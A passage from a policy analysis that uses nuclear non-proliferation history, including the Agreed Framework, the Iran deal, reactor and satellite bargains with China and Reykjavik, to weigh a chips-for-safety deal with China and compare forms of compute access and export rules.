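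Miller's other reason is that outsiders can cut off supplies that an energy programme depends on. Reactors need fresh fuel every year or two. When Miller wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear power stations, but only 12 made fuel rods for light water reactors, the most common type, and 11 of those 12 belonged to the Suppliers Group. But a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, based on Miller's article, warns that as the American nuclear industry declines, Washington is becoming less able to enforce non-proliferation through trade.

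Sweden came to depend on the United States almost by accident. Its leaders started a nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to obtain plutonium for weapons as a by-product. But the reactors used American heavy water, and using them for military purposes would have violated the spirit of Sweden's agreement with Washington. By 1963 Swedish officials had also worked out that light water reactors would be cheaper, but these needed enriched fuel from the United States, which came with inspections. Washington kept the fuel's price low to encourage countries to choose it. Hymans (2011) argues more generally that civil cooperation may often "subtly but seriously hamper" the growth of a developing country's capacity to make nuclear weapons.

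A similar plan for AI would sell China chips good and cheap enough that its developers would stop using Huawei's. Swedish officials accepted dependence because they wanted cheap electricity from a friendly country, but the Chinese government regards dependence on American technology as a danger in itself and subsidises Chinese alternatives.

### Separating supply from alliances and threats

Most of the countries that gave in had other reasons to do what Washington wanted. The table lists what suppliers could withhold in the cases Miller discusses, and what else influenced these countries.

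| Country | What suppliers could withhold | Other influences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Heavy water, later enriched fuel | Friendly relations with Washington, opposition at home | Never built a bomb |
| Japan | Uranium for a large energy programme | American nuclear protection, public opposition, the NPT | Never pursued one |
| Taiwan | Fuel for plants meant to supply half its electricity | Threats to its American protection and aid | Gave up its programme in the late 1970s |
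| South Korea | American equipment and fuel, Canadian reactors | Threats to its American protection and aid | Gave up its programme in the late 1970s |
| India and Pakistan | Nuclear trade and other benefits | Washington waived sanctions when it had other priorities | Built bombs |
| South Africa | Nuclear trade, and much else | Sanctions also targeted apartheid | Built bombs, later dismantled them |

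Taiwan offers the best direct evidence that supply mattered. At a meeting in 1977, most of the officials who discussed how to answer American demands said that Taiwan had to accept them, because nuclear power would soon provide half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. But Taiwan also relied on the United States to deter an invasion, which may also explain why it complied. It resumed secret nuclear work in the 1980s, and the United States had to stop it again in 1988.

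Miller acknowledges that Japan, Sweden, Taiwan and South Korea are easy cases for his argument, since all four were allies or friends of the United States. He does not claim to isolate the effect of fuel. He thinks the threats to security and aid played a key role in Taiwan and South Korea, and that nuclear trade gave both another strong reason to comply. Sweden is the most useful of the four for judging the effect of supply alone, because it had no formal alliance to lose, but Miller calls dependence only one significant factor there.

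The failures show two risks for a deal over chips. South Africa's leaders believed that giving up the bomb would not end the sanctions, because their opponents also wanted to end apartheid. China could reason the same way about American chip controls, which officials justify by citing China's military, surveillance and treatment of minorities as well as AI. For a deal to work, the United States would have to supply chips in return for a promise about model testing even if all those complaints remained. With India and Pakistan, the United States put other priorities first. It imposed sanctions in the late 1970s, then waived them when it needed cooperation on something else. Any American president bargaining with China over trade, Taiwan and minerals would feel the same temptation.

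None of these countries was a rival of the United States in the way China is. The United States has also offered nuclear technology to adversaries, including North Korea and Iran, and has traded it with China, but those deals worked differently from the general rules of supply.

### How far does the parallel hold?

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes the fullest case against copying these rules for AI. It argues that the nuclear regime is essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can't get elsewhere. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition. In AI, chips come closest, but smugglers have moved large numbers into China, Chinese firms may learn to make equivalents, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Trained models are software, so anyone can copy them once they are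 public.

Cullen O'Keefe, who based his own proposal on Atoms for Peace, had addressed part of this objection a year earlier in a podcast, *Cullen O'Keefe on "Chips for Peace"* (Frazier, O'Keefe and Patja, 2024). He thought data, algorithms and chips all need regulation, but chips are by far the easiest to regulate because the other two are easy to copy. He argued that ASML's lithography machines are hard to imitate, since Japanese firms that had helped develop the technology failed to build their own. O'Keefe conceded that China had unexpectedly made fairly advanced chips with older machines, and did not claim that the lead was extremely stable.

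The comparison also makes nuclear technology sound easier to control than it was. Miller cites work by Scott Kemp showing that a country with modest technical skills could build its own gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and that most countries that did so escaped detection. If so, an advanced chip factory is much harder to copy than an enrichment plant. A cartel can also still bargain despite leaks, because its leverage depends on how much more a buyer can get by agreeing than by smuggling. AI Frontiers makes a stronger argument about time. The NPT has lasted for more than half a century, while nobody can promise that the American lead in chips will last ten years.

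The other big difference is that chips have many ordinary uses. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and uranium has little use outside reactors and weapons, while AI chips can serve hospitals, banks, factories and armies. O'Keefe accepts this, and adds that limits on computing power would impose far more on people than limits on uranium do. Access to chips is worth more to China than a reactor was to Sweden, so Washington has more to offer. But it is also much harder to say which uses break the deal, because a chip looks the same whether it is translating contracts or planning an attack, whereas an inspector with the right instruments can tell reactor fuel from bomb material.

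Hatz argues that AI models, like chips, have no obvious equivalent of "weapons-grade" material, and that nobody can yet verify reliably that an advanced model is safe. She suggests agreeing on thresholds in advance. Under such "if-then commitments", developers could continue their work unless an evaluation showed that a model had a dangerous ability, which would trigger the restrictions. This would give AI something like the line between fuel and bomb material, but its reliability would depend on the tests, and the developer being tested would have reasons to want a low score.

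AI Frontiers also points out that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, whereas AI becomes more useful as its quantity and quality increase. This weakens the case for total denial, since there may be no single threshold to keep China below. It weakens the case for a trade less, because a supplier can still sell in instalments.

Once delivered, though, chips give the supplier less leverage than reactors do. A reactor stops producing electricity without new fuel, but a data centre keeps computing at the same speed for years after its owner falls out with Washington. Its chips do lose value as newer ones arrive, which gives China some reason to want the next delivery, but falling behind in computing does much less harm than losing electricity.

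Under the NPT, most members also gave up a weapon they had never built. China already trains frontier models, so it would have to restrict something it has under a chips-for-safety deal. India in 2008 is the closest match among the cases where the suppliers' own rules applied. Suppliers had refused India civil nuclear trade for decades, which made that trade valuable to it, but India already had the bomb and could wait. It accepted inspections in the part of its nuclear industry that mattered least to its weapons and repeated its promise not to test nuclear weapons, which it was already keeping. Washington also wanted India as a partner, partly as a counterweight to China. If China were the buyer, Washington would have far more reason to insist on commitments that India never had to make.

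## What happened when rival states were offered technology for restraint?

With adversaries and rivals, Washington negotiated outside the general rules of nuclear supply. It offered reactors to North Korea, relief from sanctions to Iran, reactors and satellite business to China, and a share in a missile shield to the Soviet Union. In each case, as with chips for China, it had reason to fear how the other side might use the benefits.

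### Reactors and oil for North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors check its nuclear material until 1992. It reportedly declared about 90 grams of plutonium, all from one batch of damaged fuel. But IAEA inspectors concluded that the country had reprocessed fuel several times since 1989, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. North Korea refused to let them investigate two further sites and announced that it would leave the treaty. By June 1994 American officials were considering an attack on its main nuclear complex, at Yongbyon.

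The two governments settled the crisis with the Agreed Framework, signed in Geneva on 21 October 1994. The United States would arrange for two light water reactors by a target date of 2003 (IAEA, *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994*, 1994). Until the first one was running, it would also arrange heavy fuel oil deliveries, rising to 500,000 tons a year. In return, North Korea would freeze and eventually dismantle its own reactors, which used graphite and natural uranium. Those reactors needed no foreign fuel and produced plutonium well suited to bombs. The light water reactors would have made North Korea depend on enriched fuel from abroad.

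The text divided the exchange into steps. North Korea had to complete the freeze within a month, and oil deliveries would start within three months. When much of the reactor project was finished, but before the key nuclear components arrived, North Korea would have to let the IAEA investigate its past plutonium production. It would finish dismantling the old reactors only when the new ones were complete. So neither side had to make its largest concession until the other had done a lot. But every later step depended on the construction schedule, so a delay in building the reactors would also delay the inspections and the dismantling.

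Checking the freeze was fairly easy. It covered five facilities: a small working reactor, a reprocessing plant, a fuel factory and two larger reactors still under construction. The IAEA kept inspectors in the country continuously. They sealed equipment, installed cameras and made visits at 20 minutes' to an hour's notice. In 1998 GAO reported that the IAEA was confident work at all five had stopped. GAO reported in 1999 that the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), the consortium that would build the promised reactors, had fitted meters at power plants to confirm that North Korea used the oil only for heat and electricity.

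The inspectors had much less success investigating North Korea's past plutonium production. North Korea would not let them monitor tanks of liquid waste that held evidence of earlier reprocessing. It also insisted on running some of the reprocessing equipment briefly each month, saying the equipment had to work in case the agreement collapsed. The IAEA warned that it might lose the chance to establish how much plutonium the country had made. North Korea replied that the agreement put off such questions, which was largely correct.

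Construction of the reactors fell far behind schedule. KEDO broke ground in August 1997 and began building under a full contract in 1999, but excavation for the reactor buildings started only in September 2001, according to NTI's *Geumho-Jigu Light Water Reactor Site*. South Korea had agreed to pay 70% of the estimated $4.6 billion cost, according to Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Nuclear Development Halts "Inter-Korean Light Water Reactor" Project*. The United States mainly contributed oil, which Congress funded reluctantly because Republicans who disliked the deal had won both houses less than three weeks after it was signed.

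In May 1998 North Korea complained that the oil was late, the reactors were behind schedule and American sanctions were still in place. North Korea stopped American clean-up work at Yongbyon and threatened to "open and readjust" the frozen facilities, Diamond (1998) reports in *N. Korea Warns On Nuclear Freeze Halts DOE Cleanup at Yongbyon*. North Korea had caused some of the delay itself. In 1996 one of its submarines ran aground on the South Korean coast while returning to collect agents it had landed days earlier, which delayed the reactor project by months.

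In October 2002 American officials told North Korea they knew it was secretly working on uranium enrichment, a route to the bomb that used none of the five frozen facilities. They later said the North Koreans had admitted it, which Pyongyang denied. The Agreed Framework committed North Korea to carry out an earlier declaration with South Korea that prohibited enrichment, though the framework itself does not mention enrichment. KEDO stopped the oil shipments. In December North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the NPT. It then extracted plutonium from the fuel it had kept in storage, and tested a bomb in October 2006.

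KEDO formally ended the reactor project on 31 May 2006, citing North Korea's "continued and extended failure" to take the steps it had agreed to. South Korea, which had spent about $1.1 billion on the site, also had to pay for closing it down, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Allies End North Korea Reactor Project*.

Critics of the deal think the uranium work proves that North Korea never intended to give up the bomb. Defenders reply that the work seems to have begun in earnest in the late 1990s, when the reactors promised to North Korea were already late, so it may have been a precaution in case the United States broke the deal. The evidence fits either account. The freeze was valuable to Washington because it stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years. North Korea's own two unfinished reactors could have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, but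 they decayed so badly during the freeze that it never completed them. However, the deal still left North Korea a way to build a bomb with uranium.

### Sanctions relief for Iran

The 2015 deal with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, mostly offered trade and money. Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme, and the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China agreed to relax sanctions on its oil, banks and shipping. The offer also included some technology. The other parties would help redesign a reactor at Arak to produce much less plutonium, and the United States would license sales of passenger aircraft, which Iran's ageing airlines badly needed.

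Iran agreed that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and stockpile no more than 300 kilograms of it. For ten years it would enrich with only about 5,000 of its roughly 19,000 installed centrifuges. American officials estimated that these limits lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for a bomb from two or three months to about a year.

Inspection in Iran went much further than in North Korea. The IAEA could visit the enrichment plants daily, and its instruments measured enrichment levels continuously. Inspectors also tracked uranium from the mines onwards and monitored the workshops that made centrifuge parts, so Iran would have had to hide a whole supply chain to run a secret plant. If Iran refused inspectors entry to a suspicious site, a formal procedure would settle the dispute within 24 days.

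Sanctions relief for Iran began in January 2016, only after inspectors had confirmed that Iran had shipped out most of its enriched uranium, removed about 13,000 centrifuges and filled the core of the Arak reactor with concrete. Over the next two years, the IAEA repeatedly found Iran within its limits on enrichment. Iran slightly exceeded a separate cap on heavy water twice in 2016 and corrected it both times. Iran complained that foreign banks still avoided it for fear of the remaining American sanctions.

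President Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018. He objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. A week earlier, Israel had revealed files, stolen from a Tehran warehouse, about Iran's past work on nuclear weapons, which Iran had never fully admitted. Supporters of withdrawal took the files as proof of Iran's bad faith. Washington's reasons for withdrawing did not include any finding by inspectors that Iran had exceeded the enrichment limits.

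The aircraft licences are the closest parallel to chips. Iran Air had ordered 80 aircraft from Boeing and 100 from Airbus, which also needed American licences because its planes contain American parts. When Washington revoked the licences, Iran Air had received three Airbus jets and no Boeings. The Boeing order was worth $16.6 billion at list prices, but the prospect of losing it did not keep the United States in the nuclear deal.

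European governments tried to maintain trade with Iran, but most large companies would not risk losing the American market. Iran stayed within the main limits for about a year after the withdrawal and then exceeded them in stages. It ended the additional inspections in February 2021 and began enriching uranium to 60% that April. By June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms at that level, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment plants that month. In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany used the deal's snapback clause to restore United Nations sanctions.

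The other parties could credibly threaten to restore sanctions quickly if Iran cheated, but the United States faced no comparable penalty for leaving the agreement. Iran's only strong response was to enrich more uranium, which took years to become a serious threat and eventually drew an attack. The United States, as the seller, therefore had as much of a commitment problem as Iran, the buyer. China could hurt the United States much faster, for example by restricting mineral exports again, and that ability may protect a buyer better than any wording in an agreement.

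### Reactors for China

China already had nuclear weapons when it sought American reactors in the early 1980s, so Washington's demands concerned what China sold to other countries. China was helping Pakistan's weapons programme and had been exporting nuclear materials without safeguards since 1981. According to a 1983 American intelligence estimate quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026), it did so mainly to earn foreign currency.

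The United States and China signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in July 1985. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, China's promises not to spread nuclear weapons were mostly oral. Representative Edward Markey complained that the American negotiator had written down his own understanding of Chinese policy, that Chinese officials had reportedly nodded, and that nobody had signed it. China also refused to accept IAEA safeguards on what the United States supplied. Congress let the agreement take effect but barred exports under it until the president certified, among other things, that China was not helping other countries get nuclear weapons. President Reagan never made that certification. After the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, Congress passed a law suspending nuclear cooperation with China.

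No technology was transferred under the agreement for ten years. China continued to help Pakistan's uninspected nuclear programme after the signing, as the State Department's Robert Einhorn acknowledged in testimony to Congress in February 1998 (*Einhorn Statement on Nuclear Cooperation with China*).

Serious bargaining began in 1995 over what China would have to do before the agreement could be implemented. The Americans wanted China to stop helping Pakistan's uninspected facilities, curtail its nuclear cooperation with Iran, control its exporters and join the international groups that set export rules. When Washington learned in early 1996 that a Chinese company had sold Pakistan ring magnets for its enrichment programme, it held up all Export-Import Bank loans for China for three months to put pressure on China. That May, China promised not to assist uninspected nuclear facilities anywhere.

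China made its pledge on Iran in October 1997, when President Jiang Zemin visited Washington. The Arms Control Association's *Following Summit, Clinton Looks To Activate Sino-U.S. Nuclear Accord* reports that China agreed to start no new nuclear projects with Iran and to finish only two existing ones, a very small research reactor and a factory for fuel cladding. China also cancelled the sale of a plant that would have prepared uranium for enrichment and suspended the sale of two power reactors. President Clinton signed the certifications for the US-China nuclear agreement on 12 January 1998, and the agreement could operate from March.

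Einhorn stressed that under the agreement China was now eligible for American nuclear exports but was not guaranteed any. Officials would judge each licence separately, and could refuse new ones or revoke old ones if China broke its commitments. Some members of Congress also wanted China to improve its conduct on missiles and chemicals before the agreement took effect. Einhorn rejected this as "moving the goalposts" and warned that China would doubt later American offers if Washington added conditions after China had met the original ones.

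The United States checked American equipment inside China by exchanging information and visiting the sites. Clinton's *Letter to Congressional Leaders on the China-United States Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (1998) describes a right to keep an inventory of everything supplied and to confirm its use in person. For the more important promises, about Iran and Pakistan, Washington relied on its intelligence agencies. They could look for Chinese engineers and equipment in those countries, which they were already watching closely. A promise about how a Chinese company tests a model would give the agencies no second country in which to look for violations.

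China seems to have kept the promise about Iran. The Congressional Research Service reviewed public American intelligence reports covering 1997 to 2011 and found no sign of nuclear cooperation between Iran and the Chinese government or Chinese companies. Iran finished the uranium plant by itself, so China's restraint delayed the programme but did not stop it.

Pakistan is a more mixed case. All the reactors that China has sold Pakistan are under IAEA safeguards, but the United States accepts only the first two as consistent with the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules. Critics had foreseen such a problem in January 1998, when, according to the Arms Control Association, they objected that Clinton had not insisted that China supply only countries with full-scope safeguards. In March 2025 the United States put a China-based company on its export blacklist for contributing to Pakistan's uninspected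 nuclear activities.

In 2007 Westinghouse agreed to sell China four reactors for $8 billion, along with the technology to build more. The two governments renewed their nuclear cooperation agreement in 2015, but in October 2018 the Department of Energy sharply restricted nuclear exports to China, citing Chinese efforts to obtain American technology outside the agreed channels. According to the Congressional Research Service's *New U.S. Policy Regarding Nuclear Exports to China*, American officials had worried that pumps designed for Westinghouse's reactor could help China's nuclear submarines. This risk was unrelated to Iran, so even if China fully kept its 1997 pledge, the United States could still have reason to regret the sale.

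It is hard to say how much the reactors influenced China. Its deal to sell reactors to Iran had reportedly run into trouble over money and the choice of a site, so China may have lost little by giving it up. Beijing also badly wanted a successful summit, its first state visit to Washington since the killings of 1989. Einhorn had negotiated for the administration, so he had reason to credit its offer. But the timing gives his view some support, because China's behaviour changed little when it signed the agreement in 1985 and a lot in the two and a half years when American officials were deciding whether to activate it.

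### Satellites on Chinese rockets

In September 1988 the Reagan administration decided to let American companies launch satellites on Chinese rockets. China would earn money and prestige from the launches, and the satellites would mostly belong to foreign customers. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a history of the policy up to 2003, shows how Washington used the launch licences to obtain promises about missiles. The same state organisations made China's rockets and exported its missiles, so refusing launches largely penalised those responsible for the exports.

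American law required sanctions when a foreign company transferred certain missile technology, and these sanctions also blocked satellite licences. Washington lifted sanctions three times, each time after China made a promise.

| China's promise | What Washington did in return | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| By March 1992: follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal group of supplier countries | Waived sanctions imposed in 1991 over missile technology for Pakistan | New sanctions in August 1993, again over equipment for Pakistan |
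| October 1994: no exports of ground-to-ground missiles able to carry 500 kg for 300 km | Waived the 1993 sanctions | Sales of complete missiles apparently ended, but parts and technology continued |
| November 2000: no help to any country developing nuclear-capable missiles, and a published list of controlled exports | Waived sanctions for past transfers and resumed processing satellite licences | New sanctions in September 2001 and September 2003 |

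The governments argued about what the promises covered. American officials worried most about the M-11 missile. Its advertised range was just under 300 kilometres, so China could say that selling it broke no guideline. The 1994 text addressed this by covering missiles "inherently" capable of a 300-kilometre range, since an M-11 with a lighter warhead could fly further. American officials also suspected that China had already sent Pakistan complete M-11s in November 1992. The United States did not officially conclude until November 2000 that Chinese organisations had made transfers in the most serious category, and it waived the penalty the same day.

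The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* points out that the missile transfers violated Chinese pledges and American law but no treaty. Einhorn testified in February 1998 that he believed China was keeping its promise about complete missiles but still transferring components and technology, especially to Pakistan and Iran.

Missile parts were much harder to stop than missiles because many small firms could supply them. The Congressional Research Service (2003) still cited the director of American intelligence as calling China a "key supplier" of weapons technology.

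Washington also sent mixed signals. Between 1989 and 1998 two presidents issued 13 waivers, covering 20 satellite projects, to exempt launches from the sanctions that followed the 1989 killings. Clinton signed one in July 1993, seven weeks before he imposed missile sanctions, and another in July 1994 while those sanctions were in force. Satellite industry executives, including the chief executive of Hughes, lobbied for the business. The missile sanctions of 1991 lasted ten months and those of 1993 fourteen. A Chinese official could reasonably have expected American companies to get any ban lifted before long.

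American know-how also leaked to China through the launches. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket exploded while carrying a satellite built by Loral, an American company. Insurers wanted outsiders to confirm the cause, so Loral led a review by several satellite firms. The reviewers met Chinese engineers in California and Beijing, and gave China their report before consulting the American officials who license such exports. Hughes had also worked with Chinese engineers after a launch failure in 1995. The Pentagon later found that Hughes had shown them how to correct serious flaws in their models of the forces on a rocket in flight.

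Experts disagreed about the damage. A classified Pentagon study in 1997 reportedly concluded that the two companies had significantly improved the guidance of China's nuclear missiles. Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, thought any improvement was incremental. Loral said that China had found the fault, a bad solder joint, by itself. The CIA compared 11 categories of technology in space rockets and long-range missiles and found that six were the same and four were similar, so some of the advice must have been useful for both. After October 1996 China reported 27 successful launches in a row, but its engineers might have managed that without help.

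Lockheed Martin, Loral and Hughes (jointly with Boeing) eventually agreed to settlements totalling $65 million. The safeguards had focused on the satellites, but engineers trying to please a customer passed on the valuable information. GAO's *Export Controls* had concluded in 1995 that the controls on satellite exports appeared adequate. Sellers of AI chips also send engineers to help large customers, and a licence that limits only the number of chips would not cover what those engineers teach.

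The scandal reduced what Washington could offer. Congress moved satellite licensing back to the State Department in 1999 and required the president to certify that exports of missile equipment or technology would not measurably improve Chinese rockets. China had no commercial satellite launches between 2000 and late 2003, so Washington had little launch business left to withdraw.

### A missile shield for the Soviet Union

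In 1983 President Reagan began the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on shooting down nuclear missiles, partly from space. Soviet leaders said the United States might strike first and then use such a shield to block a weakened reply. When Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev proposed halving both sides' long-range nuclear weapons. In return he wanted both countries to stay for at least ten years in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, and to confine research on those defences to laboratories.

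Reagan answered that the United States would share the benefits. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he offered to sign a treaty at once that would commit it to do so as the two sides eliminated their ballistic missiles. Gorbachev said he could not take the idea seriously. He said the Americans would not sell his country oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or "even milk factories", so handing over their most advanced technology would be "a second American Revolution". Reagan replied that he would give up the project if he thought others would not get the benefits. Gorbachev doubted that Reagan knew what the project contained.

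Reagan was probably sincere, but Gorbachev had good reasons to discount the offer. The shield did not exist, and Reagan would leave office in January 1989, so a successor would have to deliver it, possibly after the Soviet Union had destroyed many of its missiles. Any later president would also have had a military reason to refuse, because Soviet engineers who understood the shield would be better placed to defeat it. Gorbachev preferred a ban on testing outside laboratories, which would restrain the United States from the day it took effect.

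The summit ended without agreement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit*, the American side would accept ten more years of the treaty only if it could develop and test space-based defences in that time. Each side distrusted the other, and the National Security Archive (2016) notes that many American officials had treated Gorbachev's January 1986 proposal to abolish nuclear weapons as pure propaganda. In December 1987, the two countries signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles, with no sharing of defences.

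Beijing has more evidence for judging an American offer of technology than Gorbachev had, because Washington has licensed advanced chips for China. Washington also blocked the H20 and allowed it again within a few months, which makes a promise of supply over several years harder to believe.

### What went with longer compliance?

The table separates China's two bargains, because they turned out differently.

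| Bargain | Offered | Promised | How the parties checked | Who fell short | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1994 | Two reactors and fuel oil | Freeze on plutonium sites, later dismantling | Resident inspectors, seals, cameras | The US on timing, North Korea through secret uranium work | Eight years without plutonium production, then a bomb |
| Iran, 2015 | Sanctions relief, aircraft licences | Limits on enrichment | Daily access, instruments, monitoring of the supply chain | The US left in 2018, Iran exceeded the limits from 2019 | More enriched uranium and less inspection |
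| China, reactors | Eligibility for nuclear licences | No help to uninspected sites, no new nuclear work with Iran | Intelligence abroad, visits to American equipment | China over Pakistan, in Washington's view | Iran pledge apparently kept, US exports restricted from 2018 |
| China, satellites | Launch licences | Limits on missile exports | Intelligence abroad | Chinese exporters, and American firms that leaked know-how | Complete missile sales apparently ended, parts continued |
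| Soviet Union, 1986 | Future missile defences | Deep cuts in missiles | The talks never reached this stage | Nobody, since there was no deal | A missile treaty without sharing |

The promises that lasted longest required little sacrifice and covered large items that would have been hard to hide. China stopped selling reactors to Iran and complete missiles to anyone, but it was much worse at keeping its promises about components. This fits the earlier formula, in which a buyer complies when it gives up little compared with what it gains from access. By that standard, China would probably keep a promise to test its models more readily than a promise not to release them, although tests are far easier to hide than reactors.

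States under stricter inspection did not comply for longer. Iran accepted the most intrusive checks and its deal broke down soonest, while China accepted the lightest and kept its pledge on Iran for at least 14 years. Washington demands the most inspection from the governments it trusts least, and deals with those governments are fragile for other reasons, so this pattern does not show that inspection does harm.

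Support in Congress may have mattered. Congress wrote the conditions for nuclear trade with China into law, whereas presidents made the North Korean and Iranian deals without a Senate vote and faced strong opposition at home. But the Senate approved the 1972 treaty on missile defences by a large majority, and President George W. Bush still withdrew from it in 2002.

Four cases cannot settle which of these features matters. If two of the four deals lasted, a feature found in two of the cases would have a one-in-six chance of matching the successes exactly by luck. Someone who checked six unrelated features of this kind would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one perfect match. The cases are also all famous, so they may leave out quiet successes and offers that never led to a deal. People still dispute who broke the North Korean deal first.

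China's conduct towards Iran after 1997 is strong evidence that rivals sometimes keep promises of restraint made in exchange for technology. Iran's experience shows that a state can stay within the main limits it accepted and still lose the reward.

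## What could be offered, and what is it worth to China?

The United States could give China access to American compute by licensing the sale of chips, letting Chinese companies rent them, or offering only the use of finished American models. If it later withdrew that access, what China had left would depend on which of these it had been given. When the United States revoked the licences for Iran Air's new aircraft, the airline had received three of the 180 it had ordered.

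The table compares six forms of access. The last column shows what a Chinese buyer would expose to its supplier.

| Form of access | Who holds the hardware | How fast access can end | What the buyer keeps | What the supplier can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outright sale | Chinese companies | Deliveries can stop at once, but delivered chips keep working | The chips, and every model trained on them | Little after delivery |
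| Capped sale | Chinese companies | As above | A limited number of chips, and the models | Total shipments and the first buyers |
| Sale pegged to the quality of Chinese chips | Chinese companies | As above | Chips no better than Huawei's, and the models | Total shipments and the first buyers |
| Rental from American cloud companies | American companies | Hours | Trained models and other results | Who rents how much, and potentially the customer's data and models |
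| Rental from other overseas data centres | Foreign operators | Weeks or months | Trained models and other results | Whatever the operator reports |
| Use of finished American models | American developers or their cloud companies | Minutes | The models' answers | Questions and answers |

### Selling chips

An outright sale gives China the most and leaves Washington the least control. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, note that DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips imported before Washington tightened its rules in 2023. Washington could not take the chips back, even if they carried tracking devices.

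Phillips-Robins and Tan of the Carnegie Endowment estimate that the January rule, even with its 50% cap, could allow sales of as many as 2 million H200s. They put the American advantage in total AI computing power at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, and they would let it fall only to about 8 or 9 to 1. If the ratio is now 10 to 1, a fall to 9 to 1 would give China 11% more computing power, and a fall to 8 to 1 would give it 25% more. The United States could get only fairly modest safety commitments in return for an offer of that size.

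Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants a stricter version that would allow chip sales only while the United States has at least ten times as much AI computing power as China. This would work badly in a chips-for-safety deal. If Huawei made enough chips to push the ratio below ten, Washington would stop the sales even if every Chinese developer had kept its safety promises. Beijing would then have less reason to keep those promises.

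Phillips-Robins and Tan would also allow sales only of chips that match what Chinese companies can already make in commercial quantities. This would exclude the H200, which has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C. Such chips would help China only because Huawei can't make enough of its own, and they would compete with Huawei for customers. Phillips-Robins and Tan count that competition as a benefit to American companies, but Beijing would presumably see it as a reason to refuse.

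### Renting chips and models

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, considers steering Chinese demand for remote compute access toward American hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. The US government could order these companies to cut off a customer the same day.

A Chinese developer would give up privacy to get such access. A cloud company knows how many chips each customer rents and for how long. It also runs the machines that hold the customer's training data and model weights, so the developer would have to rely on encryption and contracts to protect them from a company subject to American courts. Chinese developers might accept that risk for a commercial chatbot but not for military work. The US government would welcome that, although renting could free chips inside China for the military.

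Washington has less control when a company in Malaysia or Thailand owns the chips. It can threaten to refuse the operator's next order, but first it has to learn who is using the machines. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of having "accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably to train its models. Washington does not allow Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB300. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. Kratsios spoke about a week after Moonshot's Kimi K3 model caused a stir in Silicon Valley, so if he was right, Washington acted too late to stop the training.

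Access to finished models is the easiest to end, because the developer only has to close an account. But the buyer keeps the model's answers and can use them to distil its own model. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale, switching between ways of reaching it to avoid detection. American developers have since become better at preventing distillation. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), their safeguards are part of the reason the Chinese company Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters.

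Much of the value of American models to Chinese developers therefore comes from distillation, which American developers forbid. If distillation were blocked, the offer would mainly help Chinese businesses that want a better model than they can get at home. It would also take customers from Chinese developers, so Beijing might not count it as a benefit.

### The price of a switch

Beijing has most reason to distrust the forms of access that are safest for Washington. A Chinese company that relies on rented American chips could lose them because of a dispute over Taiwan, even if it had passed every safety test.

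Under the compliance formula, the restraint a deal can support depends on the value of access multiplied by the share of that value the seller can withdraw. Suppose Washington can withdraw all the value of rented chips but only half the value of chips it has sold. A sale would then support more restraint than rental only if Beijing distrusted rental so much that it valued a rented chip less than half as much as an owned one.

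Beijing might well put rented chips above that line for a single training run, because the developer would keep the finished model. It could easily put them below the line for running a bank or a hospital network, which needs compute every day. Rental would then be a better offer for training than for everyday use, but training is what American officials most want to restrict.

### What the November rule restricts

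*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, August 2026) described a US agency's effort to map how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad, after Kimi K3 drew attention to this gap in the controls.

The November rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), applies to the chips that data centres buy. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre supplying significant compute to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre that starts serving such companies after buying its chips also needs a licence. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions".

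The threshold of 12 million units of processing performance applies to all linked data centres together, as Morrison Foerster explain, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several connected buildings. But the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers see in an online store. ByteDance could presumably still rent chips abroad to recommend videos, but its supplier would need a licence if ByteDance wanted to train a large chatbot.

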